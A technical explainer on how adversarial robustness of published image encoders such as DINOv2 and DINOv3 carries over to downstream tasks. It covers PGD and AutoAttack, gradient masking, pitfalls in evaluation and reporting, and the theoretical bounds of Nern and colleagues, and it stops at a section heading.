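# Adversarial robustness of pre-trained encoders after transfer to new tasks

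## Shared encoders and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see. Researchers first studied the problem in models that one team trained from scratch for one task. Many teams now start instead with a large general-purpose network that a company or university has trained and published, and adapt it to their own tasks. A weakness in the published network can then appear in many of the systems built on it.

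Most of the evidence on this concerns images. It may not carry over to text, where an attacker has to swap whole characters or words and cannot make slight changes to pixel values.

### One encoder, two tasks

The published network is an *encoder*. It turns an input into a vector of features, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers which researchers call the input's representation. The team that adapts the encoder adds a *head*, a small extra part that turns the features into an answer for one job, and that job is the *downstream task*. In the simplest case the head is a single matrix of weights. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, write the whole model as

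f(x) = W g(x)

where x is the image, g is the encoder and W is the head, with one row for each possible answer. The score of an answer is a weighted sum of the features, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score.

DINOv3, a family of image encoders that Meta shares with the public, is a good running example. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained it by self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels, and did not aim it at any particular downstream task. Roughly, the network learns to give similar features to different altered views of the same picture.

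A hospital team might download the encoder to find signs of disease in chest X-rays, while a team working on driving might use it to label every pixel of a street photograph as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Researchers have built systems like both. For road scenes, Siméoni and colleagues froze all 7 billion parameters of their largest encoder and trained only a linear head on Cityscapes, a collection of street images. It scored 81.1 out of 100 on a measure of how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, the best of the encoders they compared.

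Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, used 816,183 radiographs from seven collections. None of their starting encoders had been pre-trained on medical images. They mostly trained smaller DINOv3 encoders together with the head, and these did better than the frozen 7-billion-parameter encoder. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) also reports competitive results on chest X-rays with a frozen encoder and a linear head, but on pathology slides DINOv3 did no better than an older generic network. The same pre-training can therefore be used in both hospitals and cars, though it does not work equally well in every field.

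### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with an imperceptible, carefully chosen perturbation that changes a network's prediction. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that these examples arise mainly because neural networks behave largely linearly. If a score is exactly linear and an attacker shifts every input number by ε in whichever direction raises the score, it rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each shift is tiny, but the effects add up across the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

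The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses much the same definition. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which change the input to a model already in use but leave its weights unchanged. The taxonomy separates these from poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself.

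To measure resistance to such attacks, researchers have to fix how large a change they allow. This limit is the *perturbation budget*, ε, and it always comes with a norm, a rule for measuring size. Each pixel of a colour image is usually stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number in the image at once, each by at most 8 levels up or down, or about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

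According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses an ε of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. RobustBench also has a CIFAR-10 category with a budget of 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance. How much change a given ε allows depends on the norm. In the ℓ2 norm, a budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 127 levels in one number, or a little over 2 levels in each of the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture.

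The budget is also only a stand-in for "looks the same to a person". A change of eight levels is hard to notice in a photograph of a street, but it may alter the medical content of a chest X-ray, where some findings are faint.

### How projected gradient descent works

Finding the most damaging change within the budget is a search problem, and the standard method is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their work. The update is

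xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from y. The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed budget around the original.

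Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, used typical settings, with a budget of 8/255, 20 steps of 2/255 each, and a random starting point inside the budget. The random start might move the earlier red value of 120 to 127. The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the loss and works backwards to the gradient. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, so if raising the red value increases the loss, the value goes up by exactly 2 levels, to 129. That is 9 levels from the original and over budget, so the projection pulls it back to 128. Every other number in the image is updated the same way at the same time. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats the step.

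Twenty steps of 2 levels allow 40 levels of total movement within a range only 16 levels wide, so a number can reverse direction along the way. The word "descent" is a little confusing because the attacker climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. The earlier attack by Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.

Published weights are important because PGD in this form needs the gradient, and an attacker needs the weights to compute the gradient exactly.

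### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

*Clean accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly without an attack. *Robust accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained a linear head for CIFAR-10 on top of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. With the larger of their two DINOv2 encoders, clean accuracy was 98%, and robust accuracy under the PGD attack with the settings above was 0%.

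A robust accuracy of 60% would show only that this attack failed on 60% of inputs, and a better attack might succeed on them. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts how Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 defended models. The published robust accuracies were too high, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become a common standard, and RobustBench uses it.

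Robust accuracy also differs from resistance to accidental damage, although people use the word "robust" for both. Siméoni and colleagues found that DINOv3 had the lowest error of the encoders they compared on photographs with blur, noise and similar faults. That resistance is useful in a car with a dirty camera, but the test didn't use noise chosen to make the model fail. DINOv2 also did well on this test, yet the accuracy of smaller DINOv2 models fell to zero under PGD.

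The best-known defence is *adversarial training*, which means training on adversarial examples made afresh as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as one formula:

min_θ E( max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The inner part is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the perturbation δ within the budget that maximizes the loss. The outer part is the training, which finds the weights θ that minimize this worst-case loss on average (E) over the data. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each image in a training batch, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and repeats with the next batch.

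If the true inner maximum is small enough on an input, no permitted perturbation can fool the model there. PGD finds a bad perturbation but does not prove that it is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images, found that the runs ended at very similar losses, and conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients would not do much better than PGD. This is decent evidence, but not a guarantee. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests, a large advance in 2017.

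Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every training image needs its own attack. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) puts the usual number of attack steps at ten and the compute at about ten times that of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why a shared encoder changes the problem

An attacker who wants to run PGD against a private model first has to steal the weights or build a substitute. But if the model contains a public encoder, the attacker can download most of the network. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) studies an attacker who takes the encoder from a public platform and uses it to make adversarial examples, aiming to fool whatever downstream model is built on it.

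The formula for a linear head shows why this could work. If both teams leave the encoder frozen, a perturbation δ changes the scores by

W g(x + δ) − W g(x) = W ( g(x + δ) − g(x) )

The perturbation affects the answer only by moving the features, so an attacker who can move them a long way has a fair chance of changing the answer without seeing W. The attack can fail if W gives little weight to the direction in which the features moved. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), which measured such attacks, calls public encoders "a critical security concern".

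The number of systems at risk also grows. NIST warns that organisations become more vulnerable to attacks as they rely more on pre-trained models, whether they use them directly or fine-tune them. An encoder is harder to replace than a faulty software library, which a supplier can fix with an update that everyone installs. A new version of the encoder gives different features, so the hospital and the road team would each have to train and test their heads again. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives a larger example in PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images and contains a frozen image encoder called SigLIP. Applying adversarial training to that encoder would require retraining the whole model.

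The downstream team could try to repair its own copy with adversarial training, but it often has too little data. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* describes this problem as common in practice, including in aerospace and medical imaging. Among the X-ray collections that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used, the largest has 153,255 training images and the children's collection has 7,728. Both are small next to the hundreds of millions of natural images that the developers of DINOv2 had for pre-training. Only some hospitals, then, could make a serious attempt at adversarial training.

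It is difficult to make an encoder robust during pre-training because the formula for adversarial training contains a label y and a loss L, and both come from a task that does not exist yet. The developer can instead use a goal that needs no labels, such as keeping the features as stable as possible under attack, but still has to guess which attack budget and which changes in the features will matter later. The hospital may care about a faint shadow in one lung, and the road team about the outline of a pedestrian.

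*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* assumes that the downstream team cannot control the pre-training and does not know the original data or training method. But the team has the released weights and full control over how it uses them.

### Robustness transfer and attack transfer

In this field, "transfer" has two meanings that readers often confuse. *Robustness transfer*, the sense used in the title of the paper by Nern and colleagues, means that an encoder's resistance to attack carries over to a model adapted from it. *Attack transfer* means that an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported attack transfer in 2013 between networks with different numbers of layers, and even between networks trained on different subsets of the data.

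The hospital wants a robust encoder to give it a robust X-ray model, which is called robustness transfer, while limiting attack transfer, where an adversarial image crafted on the public encoder also fools the X-ray model.

Testing a network only with transferred attacks can overstate its robustness. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 64% accuracy against adversarial examples made on other models, but only 46% against examples made on the network itself.

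Researchers still only partly understand how much transferring a pre-trained encoder to new tasks affects the transfer of adversarial examples between models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that attacks passed between detectors of faked images much more readily when the detectors shared their pre-training. The paper leaves for later experiments whether robust pre-training would reduce this effect.

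## How robustness is measured after transfer

The measured robustness of a model built on a pre-trained encoder depends on the encoder, the downstream images, the way the encoder is adapted, the target of the attack, the perturbation budget and the metric. Published results often differ in several of these at once.

A difference in robustness between two encoders can have several causes. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared seven self-supervised encoders with one trained on labels, all pre-trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. DINOv2 did not fit this comparison well because, as they explain in the *Supplementary Material*, its developers used over 140 million images and trained the smaller versions to copy the largest one. If DINOv2 does better than another encoder, the reason could be the data,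 the size or the training method.

The downstream data can affect robust accuracy more than the encoder does. In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) adapted one robust encoder to six tasks with the same method and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 52% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 17% on photographs of 120 dog breeds.

### Ways of adapting the encoder

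RobustSSL, a public benchmark for encoders made robust without labels, defines the first three adaptation methods in this table. The others are common in practice.

| Way of adapting | Encoder | Head | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear fine-tuning | frozen | trained | clean |
| Adversarial linear fine-tuning | frozen | trained | adversarial |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | trained | trained | adversarial |
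| Ordinary full fine-tuning | trained | trained | clean |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | frozen at first, then trained | trained | usually clean |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | mostly frozen, with small trained additions | trained | either |

Standard linear fine-tuning, or linear probing on clean images, comes closest to testing the encoder itself. Adaptation uses no adversarial examples, so nearly all of the model's robustness has to come from the frozen features. The head still matters somewhat, because two heads with the same clean accuracy can rely on fragile features to different degrees. Adversarial linear fine-tuning keeps the same features, so any gain in robustness over the standard version comes from the head.

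Robust accuracy after adversarial full fine-tuning depends on both the encoder and the downstream training. Separating their contributions requires repeating the experiment from an ordinary encoder. Xu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100. A widely used fine-tuning method reached 30.1% robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack when it started from a robust encoder, and 13.3% from an ordinary one. With TWINS, which also uses the encoder's original normalisation statistics, the figures were 30.4% and 26.2%. Robust pre-training therefore raised robust accuracy by about 17 points with the first method and 4 with TWINS, so the measured gain depends on the fine-tuning method as well as the encoder.

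RobustSSL leaves out ordinary full fine-tuning, which a downstream team that isn't thinking about attacks may well choose. Testing it shows how much robustness survives when training on clean data can change every weight.

In ordinary full fine-tuning, the new head starts with random weights, and its early errors can push the encoder's weights in unhelpful directions. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning addresses this by training the head alone before updating the encoder. Comparing the two methods shows how much of any lost robustness came from the random head.

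Parameter-efficient methods train only a small number of additional weights. *Adapters* are extra layers inside the network, which slow it down slightly. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it holds 1,048,576 weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together hold 16,384, or 1.6% as many. After training, the team can add BA to W₀, so the model runs no slower than before. A tester can vary the rank to study how robustness depends on how much the encoder changes.

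AutoLoRa belongs with adversarial full fine-tuning, despite its name. It trains the whole encoder on adversarial examples, uses a LoRA branch only for the clean images, and discards that branch before deployment.

### Embedding attacks and task attacks

An *embedding attack* ignores the head and the labels. With g as the encoder and δ as the perturbation, it looks for

max_δ ‖ g(x + δ) − g(x) ‖, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

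which is the largest movement of the features within the budget. PGD can search for it, but only from a random starting point. At the clean image the distance is zero, its smallest possible value, so there is no slope to climb.

A *task attack* uses the complete model and the correct label y:

max_δ L( W g(x + δ), y ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

For a classifier, L is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. A road-scene model classifies every pixel, so L is the sum of the losses over all pixels in the image.

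An embedding attack and a task attack can give different results on the same image. Suppose an encoder produces two features, and the head uses only the first. The model answers correctly as long as that feature is above zero, and on one image it is 1.5. Within the budget, the attacker can either lower the first feature by 2 or move the second by 10. An embedding attack makes the larger change, which is to the second feature, so the answer stays correct. A task attack lowers the first feature to −0.5, and the answer becomes wrong.

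A successful embedding attack exposes a real mistake by the model, but when one fails, a task attack with the same budget may still work. Robust accuracy is supposed to count the images on which no permitted perturbation causes an error, so the tester has to search for perturbations using everything that affects the model's answer, including the head, any normalisation layers and any resizing of the image. Full fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so an embedding attack on the public version tests whether perturbations made for that version transfer to the fine-tuned model.

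Embedding attacks are also useful to developers who don't know what others will build with their encoder. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) studies the security of encoders without assuming any downstream task. Some related attacks use one perturbation that works on many images. Çağatan and colleagues describe L4A, which targets an encoder's lowest layers because fine-tuning tends to change those least. Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked both the features and the output of the downstream task, so readers can compare the results.

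Outside classification, the metric also depends on the task. *Dithering Defense* uses one DINOv2 encoder for several tasks and scores segmentation by the overlap between predicted and true regions, depth estimation by the size of the error, and image retrieval by the quality of the ranking. A higher score is better for segmentation but worse for depth estimation. The two scores also have no common unit, so they can't be compared to tell which task an attack damaged more.

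### The four parts of AutoAttack

Even a task attack gives only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the exact value is generally intractable even for very small networks. Certificates, which are proofs of robustness, give a lower limit. Most published figures are upper limits, so they overstate robustness when the attack is weak.

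The weak point of ordinary PGD is that someone has to choose its settings. A poor step size can make a fragile model look robust, and the person choosing is often the one who built the defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, fixed the settings of four attacks in advance and kept them the same for every model:

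- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the cross-entropy loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best image found so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with another loss, described below. It tries to push the model towards each of the nine wrong answers with the highest scores.
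- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer to one of those nine, and then the tester checks whether it fits the budget.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The gradient-based attacks run for 100 steps each. RobustBench applies four attacks in order, running each one only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

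The choice of attack can change the comparison between methods as well as the absolute numbers. On dog-breed classification, two of the fine-tuning methods that Xu and colleagues tested were 0.45 percentage points apart in accuracy under ten-step PGD (24.87% and 25.32%) and 4.71 points apart under AutoAttack (12.73% and 17.44%).

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Evaluations include such different attacks mainly because of *gradient masking*, in which adversarial examples exist near an input but the model's gradient gives no useful direction towards them.

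Large scores alone can cause this. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a score of 5 and the only other answer a score of 2. The probability of the correct answer is about 95%, and PGD can use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. If all the scores are multiplied by 100, the model still gives the same answer to every image, so it is just as easy to fool. But the probability of the correct answer is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the attack fails.

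Croce and Hein found this in published models. One CIFAR-10 classifier kept 79.7% accuracy under APGD-CE and 40.2% under the full set. Another went from 89.5% to 0%. Their replacement loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids the scaling problem. Its basic form is

DLR = − ( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z_y is the score of the correct answer, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

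Masking could arise by accident in transferred models. When a linear head separates the training images perfectly, further training tends to enlarge its weights, and the scores grow with them. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), a linear head on features from an image-generating network kept 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD but 5% under AutoAttack, though the paper does not show that masking caused the gap. These figures need some caution, because the paper also reports slightly higher accuracy under ten-step PGD than on clean images, which a working attack should not produce.

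AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One defended model had 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, whose Square Attack component found many errors that the gradient-based attacks missed. Accuracy fell to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. Such a warning is a reason to write an *adaptive attack*, designed for the particular defence.

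RobustBench accepts only models that have useful gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and do not run an optimisation while answering. Its developers do not trust a fixed set of attacks to evaluate other models. Rounding pixel values breaks the first condition, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. *Dithering Defense* applies dithering before the encoder, which involves this kind of rounding, so a tester has to replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Even adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, depend on the skill of whoever writes them. Croce and colleagues report that Tramèr and co-authors broke several defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

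The targeted DLR loss uses the fourth-highest class score, so it isn't defined for downstream tasks with fewer than four classes, such as labeling X-rays "disease" or "no disease". A team evaluating a model on such a task has to change the attack set and should report how.

### A ranking that reversed

Parmar's *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, a small project at the Indian Institute of Science, shows how much these details can matter. Parmar trained linear heads for ImageNet on three large frozen encoders and attacked them with a budget of 1/255. The table compares MoCo v3-Large with DINOv2-Giant.

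| Robust accuracy at 1/255 | DINOv2-Giant | MoCo v3-Large |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.12% | 5.98% |
| AutoAttack | 3.28% | 3.88% |
| AutoAttack, head without batch normalisation | 3.08% | 6.26% |

DINOv2-Giant looks twice as robust as MoCo under PGD but slightly less robust under AutoAttack. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered DINOv2-Giant's score by 8.84 points and MoCo's by only 2.10, so the PGD ranking partly reflected how well PGD worked on each model.

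The batch normalisation layer in the head subtracts each feature's average, divides by the feature's spread and multiplies by a learned scale. After training, all of these are fixed numbers, so the layer and the linear layer after it act as a single linear layer. Removing batch normalisation therefore does not change what kinds of decision the model can make. The small loss of 1.78 points in MoCo's clean accuracy suggests that Parmar retrained the head after the removal. If so, the training only arrived at different weights.

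Those weights were much less fragile for MoCo. Its accuracy rose from 5.98% to 11.32% under PGD, and also rose under AutoAttack. Gradient masking can't explain the increase, because removing a mask should make attacks more successful. Parmar found that the layer's average scale was above 1 for MoCo and below 1 for DINOv2, whose robustness fell when the layer was removed. The layer may have stretched some of MoCo's easily disturbed features, and the head may have come to rely on them. Either way, the head caused part of the encoder's apparent weakness.

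Parmar does not state the number of test images, which affects how far the reversal can be trusted. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.02 points, which would fit a test set of 5,000. If that is the size, the 0.60-point gap under AutoAttack is only 30 images and could be due to chance, while the 3.18-point gap without batch normalisation is 159 images, which is hard to attribute to chance. At these accuracy levels, both models fail on more than nine images in ten. Parmar's account is a short project summary that also omits the number of PGD steps, and no full paper seems to be public. It is good evidence that the attack and the head can change a ranking, but weak evidence about which encoder is better.

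### Budgets, image sizes and learning rates

Robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows, but how quickly it falls differs between models. Croce and Hein tested a randomised classifier on CIFAR-10 that kept 48.0% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 9.9% at 8/255. A different classifier kept 45.6% at 8/255. Comparing the 48.0% with the 45.6%, without accounting for the different budgets, would make the two classifiers seem about equally robust.

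No formula converts a result at 1/255 into one at 4/255 or 8/255, and the ranking of two models can even reverse as the budget grows. Results at different budgets can be compared only when one model does better under a larger budget than another does under a smaller one. In RobustBench, an adversarially trained 18-layer network had a clean accuracy of only 52.9% on ImageNet but kept 25.3% accuracy at 4/255. It can't do worse at 1/255, so it is clearly more robust there than DINOv2-Giant with its linear head.

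The attack budget also needs a clear unit. Çağatan and colleagues list ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25 and 1 without a unit in their table of attack settings. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image, so they presumably mean 0.25/255 and 1/255.

Resizing an image changes what an attacker can do with a given budget. Xu and colleagues enlarged CIFAR pictures from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 to match their encoder, so each original pixel covers a block of 49. An attacker who acts before the enlargement controls 3,072 numbers, while one who acts afterwards controls 150,528 and can change neighbouring pixels in opposite directions within what was one pixel. Both tests would carry the label "CIFAR-10, 8/255". In the ℓ2 norm, the budget itself would need adjusting, since copying every pixel 49 times makes the norm of the same visible change seven times as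 large.

RobustBench uses a perturbation limit of 4/255 for all ImageNet models regardless of input size, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting attack searches are not fully comparable. For a deployed system, it makes sense to apply the test attack at the point where a real attacker could interfere. If an attacker could alter the original X-ray file, the test has to include the step that shrinks the image.

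Learning rates distort results less visibly. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with LoRA at six learning rates, changing nothing else, and average accuracy ranged from 61.1% to 77.6%. The experiment involved no attacks, and language models may differ from image encoders, but a gap that large could easily hide the effect of pre-training.

Different encoders also need different training settings. RobustSSL's standard fine-tuning method requires users to set the learning rate and batch size separately for each encoder. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports that earlier benchmarks of adversarial robustness used one setting for every model, whereas its own 1,440 training configurations use tuned settings. An encoder that happens to suit the shared setting gets an advantage unrelated to its features.

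Even a small effect can matter when the gaps between methods are small. When Xu and colleagues gave TWINS an automatic learning-rate schedule, its robust accuracy on a set of texture photographs fell by 1.31 points and its clean accuracy rose by 2.10. In their main comparison with the smaller of two encoders, AutoLoRa beat TWINS by 0.76 to 2.47 points under PGD. Xu and colleagues also chose the final version of each model by its PGD accuracy on the test images, which makes all the reported figures somewhat optimistic.

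### Relative drops and averages

Some papers report the percentage of clean accuracy that a model loses under attack. This measure can favour a model with lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Çağatan and colleagues found that the accuracy of SimCLR, a self-supervised encoder, fell from 68.9% to 32.1% under attack, a relative drop of 53%. The accuracy of the encoder trained on labels fell from 76.1% to 34.5%, a drop of 55%. SimCLR is more robust by this measure, but the encoder trained on labels classified more images correctly with and without an attack.

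Their figures under attack are also averages over many methods, from strong gradient-based attacks to perturbations made without seeing any data. If three attacks leave a model with 0%, 60% and 60% accuracy, the average is 40%, but an attacker would use the first and reduce accuracy to 0%. An average can help compare encoders under a fixed mixture of attacks, but it isn't comparable to an AutoAttack figure, because AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its attacks succeeds.

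*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) controls for differences in clean accuracy by testing each group of models only on images that every model in the group classifies correctly, so all of them start from 100%. This excludes between 31% and 49% of the images, depending on the group, and the remaining images are probably easier. The method can rank models within a group, but the scores are a poor guide to performance on the full test set, and the paper does not compare their size between groups.

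A simpler method is to report clean and robust accuracy side by side, with an undefended model for reference. The reference shows how far a robust model's clean accuracy falls below an ordinary model's. *VanillaBench* reports that the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models in RobustBench average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy, and that ordinary models of the same architectures score 8.5 points higher on clean images. For a transferred model, the matching reference is an ordinary encoder of the same architecture, adapted to the same task.

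### What a report needs to state

For another team to repeat a test, the report needs to give:

- the exact encoder release, its pre-training data, and the budget of any adversarial pre-training
- the downstream dataset, the number of test images, and every change to their size
- which weights the team trained and on what images, all the layers in the head, and how the team chose the learning rate and the final version
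- whether the attack used the complete adapted model, with its loss, steps, step size, restarts and software version
- the norm, the budget with its unit, and whether the perturbation came before or after resizing
- clean accuracy, robust accuracy counted over all attacks together, the same figures for an undefended reference model, and the variation between repeated training runs

Publishing the adapted weights helps as well, because other people can then try attacks that did not exist when the team ran its test.

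## Mathematical bounds from the encoder to the new task

A team choosing an encoder would like to know how robust the finished model will be before building it. Nern and colleagues proved two theorems that partly answer this question. Both theorems apply to a model f(x) = W g(x), where W is a linear head on an encoder g, and their bounds depend on how far an attacker can move the encoder's features.

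### When a prediction cannot change

The head gives every possible answer a score, or *logit*. Suppose the model's answer on a clean image is y, and let j be any rival answer, with W_y and W_j as their rows of weights. Under attack, the lead of y over j becomes

(W_y − W_j) g(x + δ) = (W_y − W_j) g(x) + (W_y − W_j) ( g(x + δ) − g(x) )

The first term on the right is the lead on the clean image. The second is the change that the attacker causes. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths, so the attacker can reduce the lead by at most ‖W_y − W_j‖₂ · ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂. The lead therefore stays positive if

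‖ g(x + δ) − g(x) ‖₂ < ( f(x)_y − f(x)_j ) / ‖ W_y − W_j ‖₂

The second theorem is that the prediction cannot change if this holds for every rival j and every perturbation within the budget. The ratio on the right is the distance from the image's features to the boundary where y and j tie.

The answer with the second-highest score isn't always the easiest one for an attacker to reach. For example, suppose the correct answer scores 3 points higher than one wrong answer, and the difference between their weight vectors has length 2. The features can move any distance less than 3/2 = 1.5 without that wrong answer getting the higher score. Suppose the correct answer also scores 4 points higher than another wrong answer, but the difference between those weight vectors has length 4. The limit for that answer is only 4/4 = 1.0, so the limit for this image is 1.0.

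If the features move further than the limit, the theorem leaves the outcome open. The answer may change or stay the same.

### The bound on the loss

The other theorem, which comes first in the paper, concerns the average loss. It also covers tasks such as regression, where the model outputs a number and there are no rival answers. With L for the expected loss on clean inputs and L_adv for the expected loss under attack, it states that, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

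L_adv − L ≤ ‖W‖ · C₁ · S + C₂ √( ln(2/ρ) / (2n) )

S = the average over n images of max ‖ g(x + δ) − g(x) ‖₂, with ‖δ‖ < ε

S is the *sensitivity score*, the average largest movement of the features. ‖W‖ is the size of the head, measured in a way that depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, it is the length of the longest row of W. C₁ limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change. For cross-entropy, it is 2, because an attack can lower the correct class's score and raise another class's score at the same time.

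The reasoning resembles the earlier proof. If the features move by a distance s, each score changes by at most s times the length of its row of weights. The cross-entropy loss then changes by at most twice the largest change in any score. Averaging over the images gives the first term of the bound.

The second term allows for the chance that the n images are unrepresentative. C₂ is the largest possible loss. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, this term is about 0.014 times C₂. The images must be independent samples that were not used to train the model.

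The hospital from the earlier example could estimate S on unlabelled X-rays before training anything, because an embedding attack needs no labels and no head. But the bound also depends on the size of the head, and the hospital doesn't know W until it has trained the head.

### Tests on two robust encoders

Nern and colleagues tested both theorems on two adversarially trained encoders from RobustBench, one trained on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and the other on ImageNet. They trained linear heads on clean images for three new tasks: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forests and streets).

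They ran 20-step PGD on each model as a task attack and as an embedding attack. The budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder. In the table, the normalised loss gap is the rise in loss under attack divided by ‖W‖ · C₁. If the theorem holds, this gap can't exceed the sensitivity score.

| Encoder's training data | New task | Sensitivity score | Normalised loss gap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the condition |
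|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.09 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.08 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 1.11 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 2.33 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.05 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

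As the theorems predict, the loss gap stays below the sensitivity score in every row, and every image that met the second theorem's condition also resisted the attack.

But the bounds are very loose. The sensitivity score is between 12 and 55 times the normalised loss gap. In the first row of the table, the longest row of W has length 4.4, so the theorem allows the loss to rise by about 8.6 (2 × 4.4 × 0.98), while the actual rise was 0.74. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so the bound would still hold if the attack made the model much worse than random guessing.

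The condition on single predictions also misses most of the robust images. In the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, 42.2% of images resisted the attack but only 13.4% met the condition. Another table gives 11.3% instead of 13.4% for what appears to be the same test, and 4.6% instead of 10.1% for Fashion-MNIST. The paper doesn't explain these differences, but the condition misses most of the robust images with either set of figures.

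### Where the slack comes from

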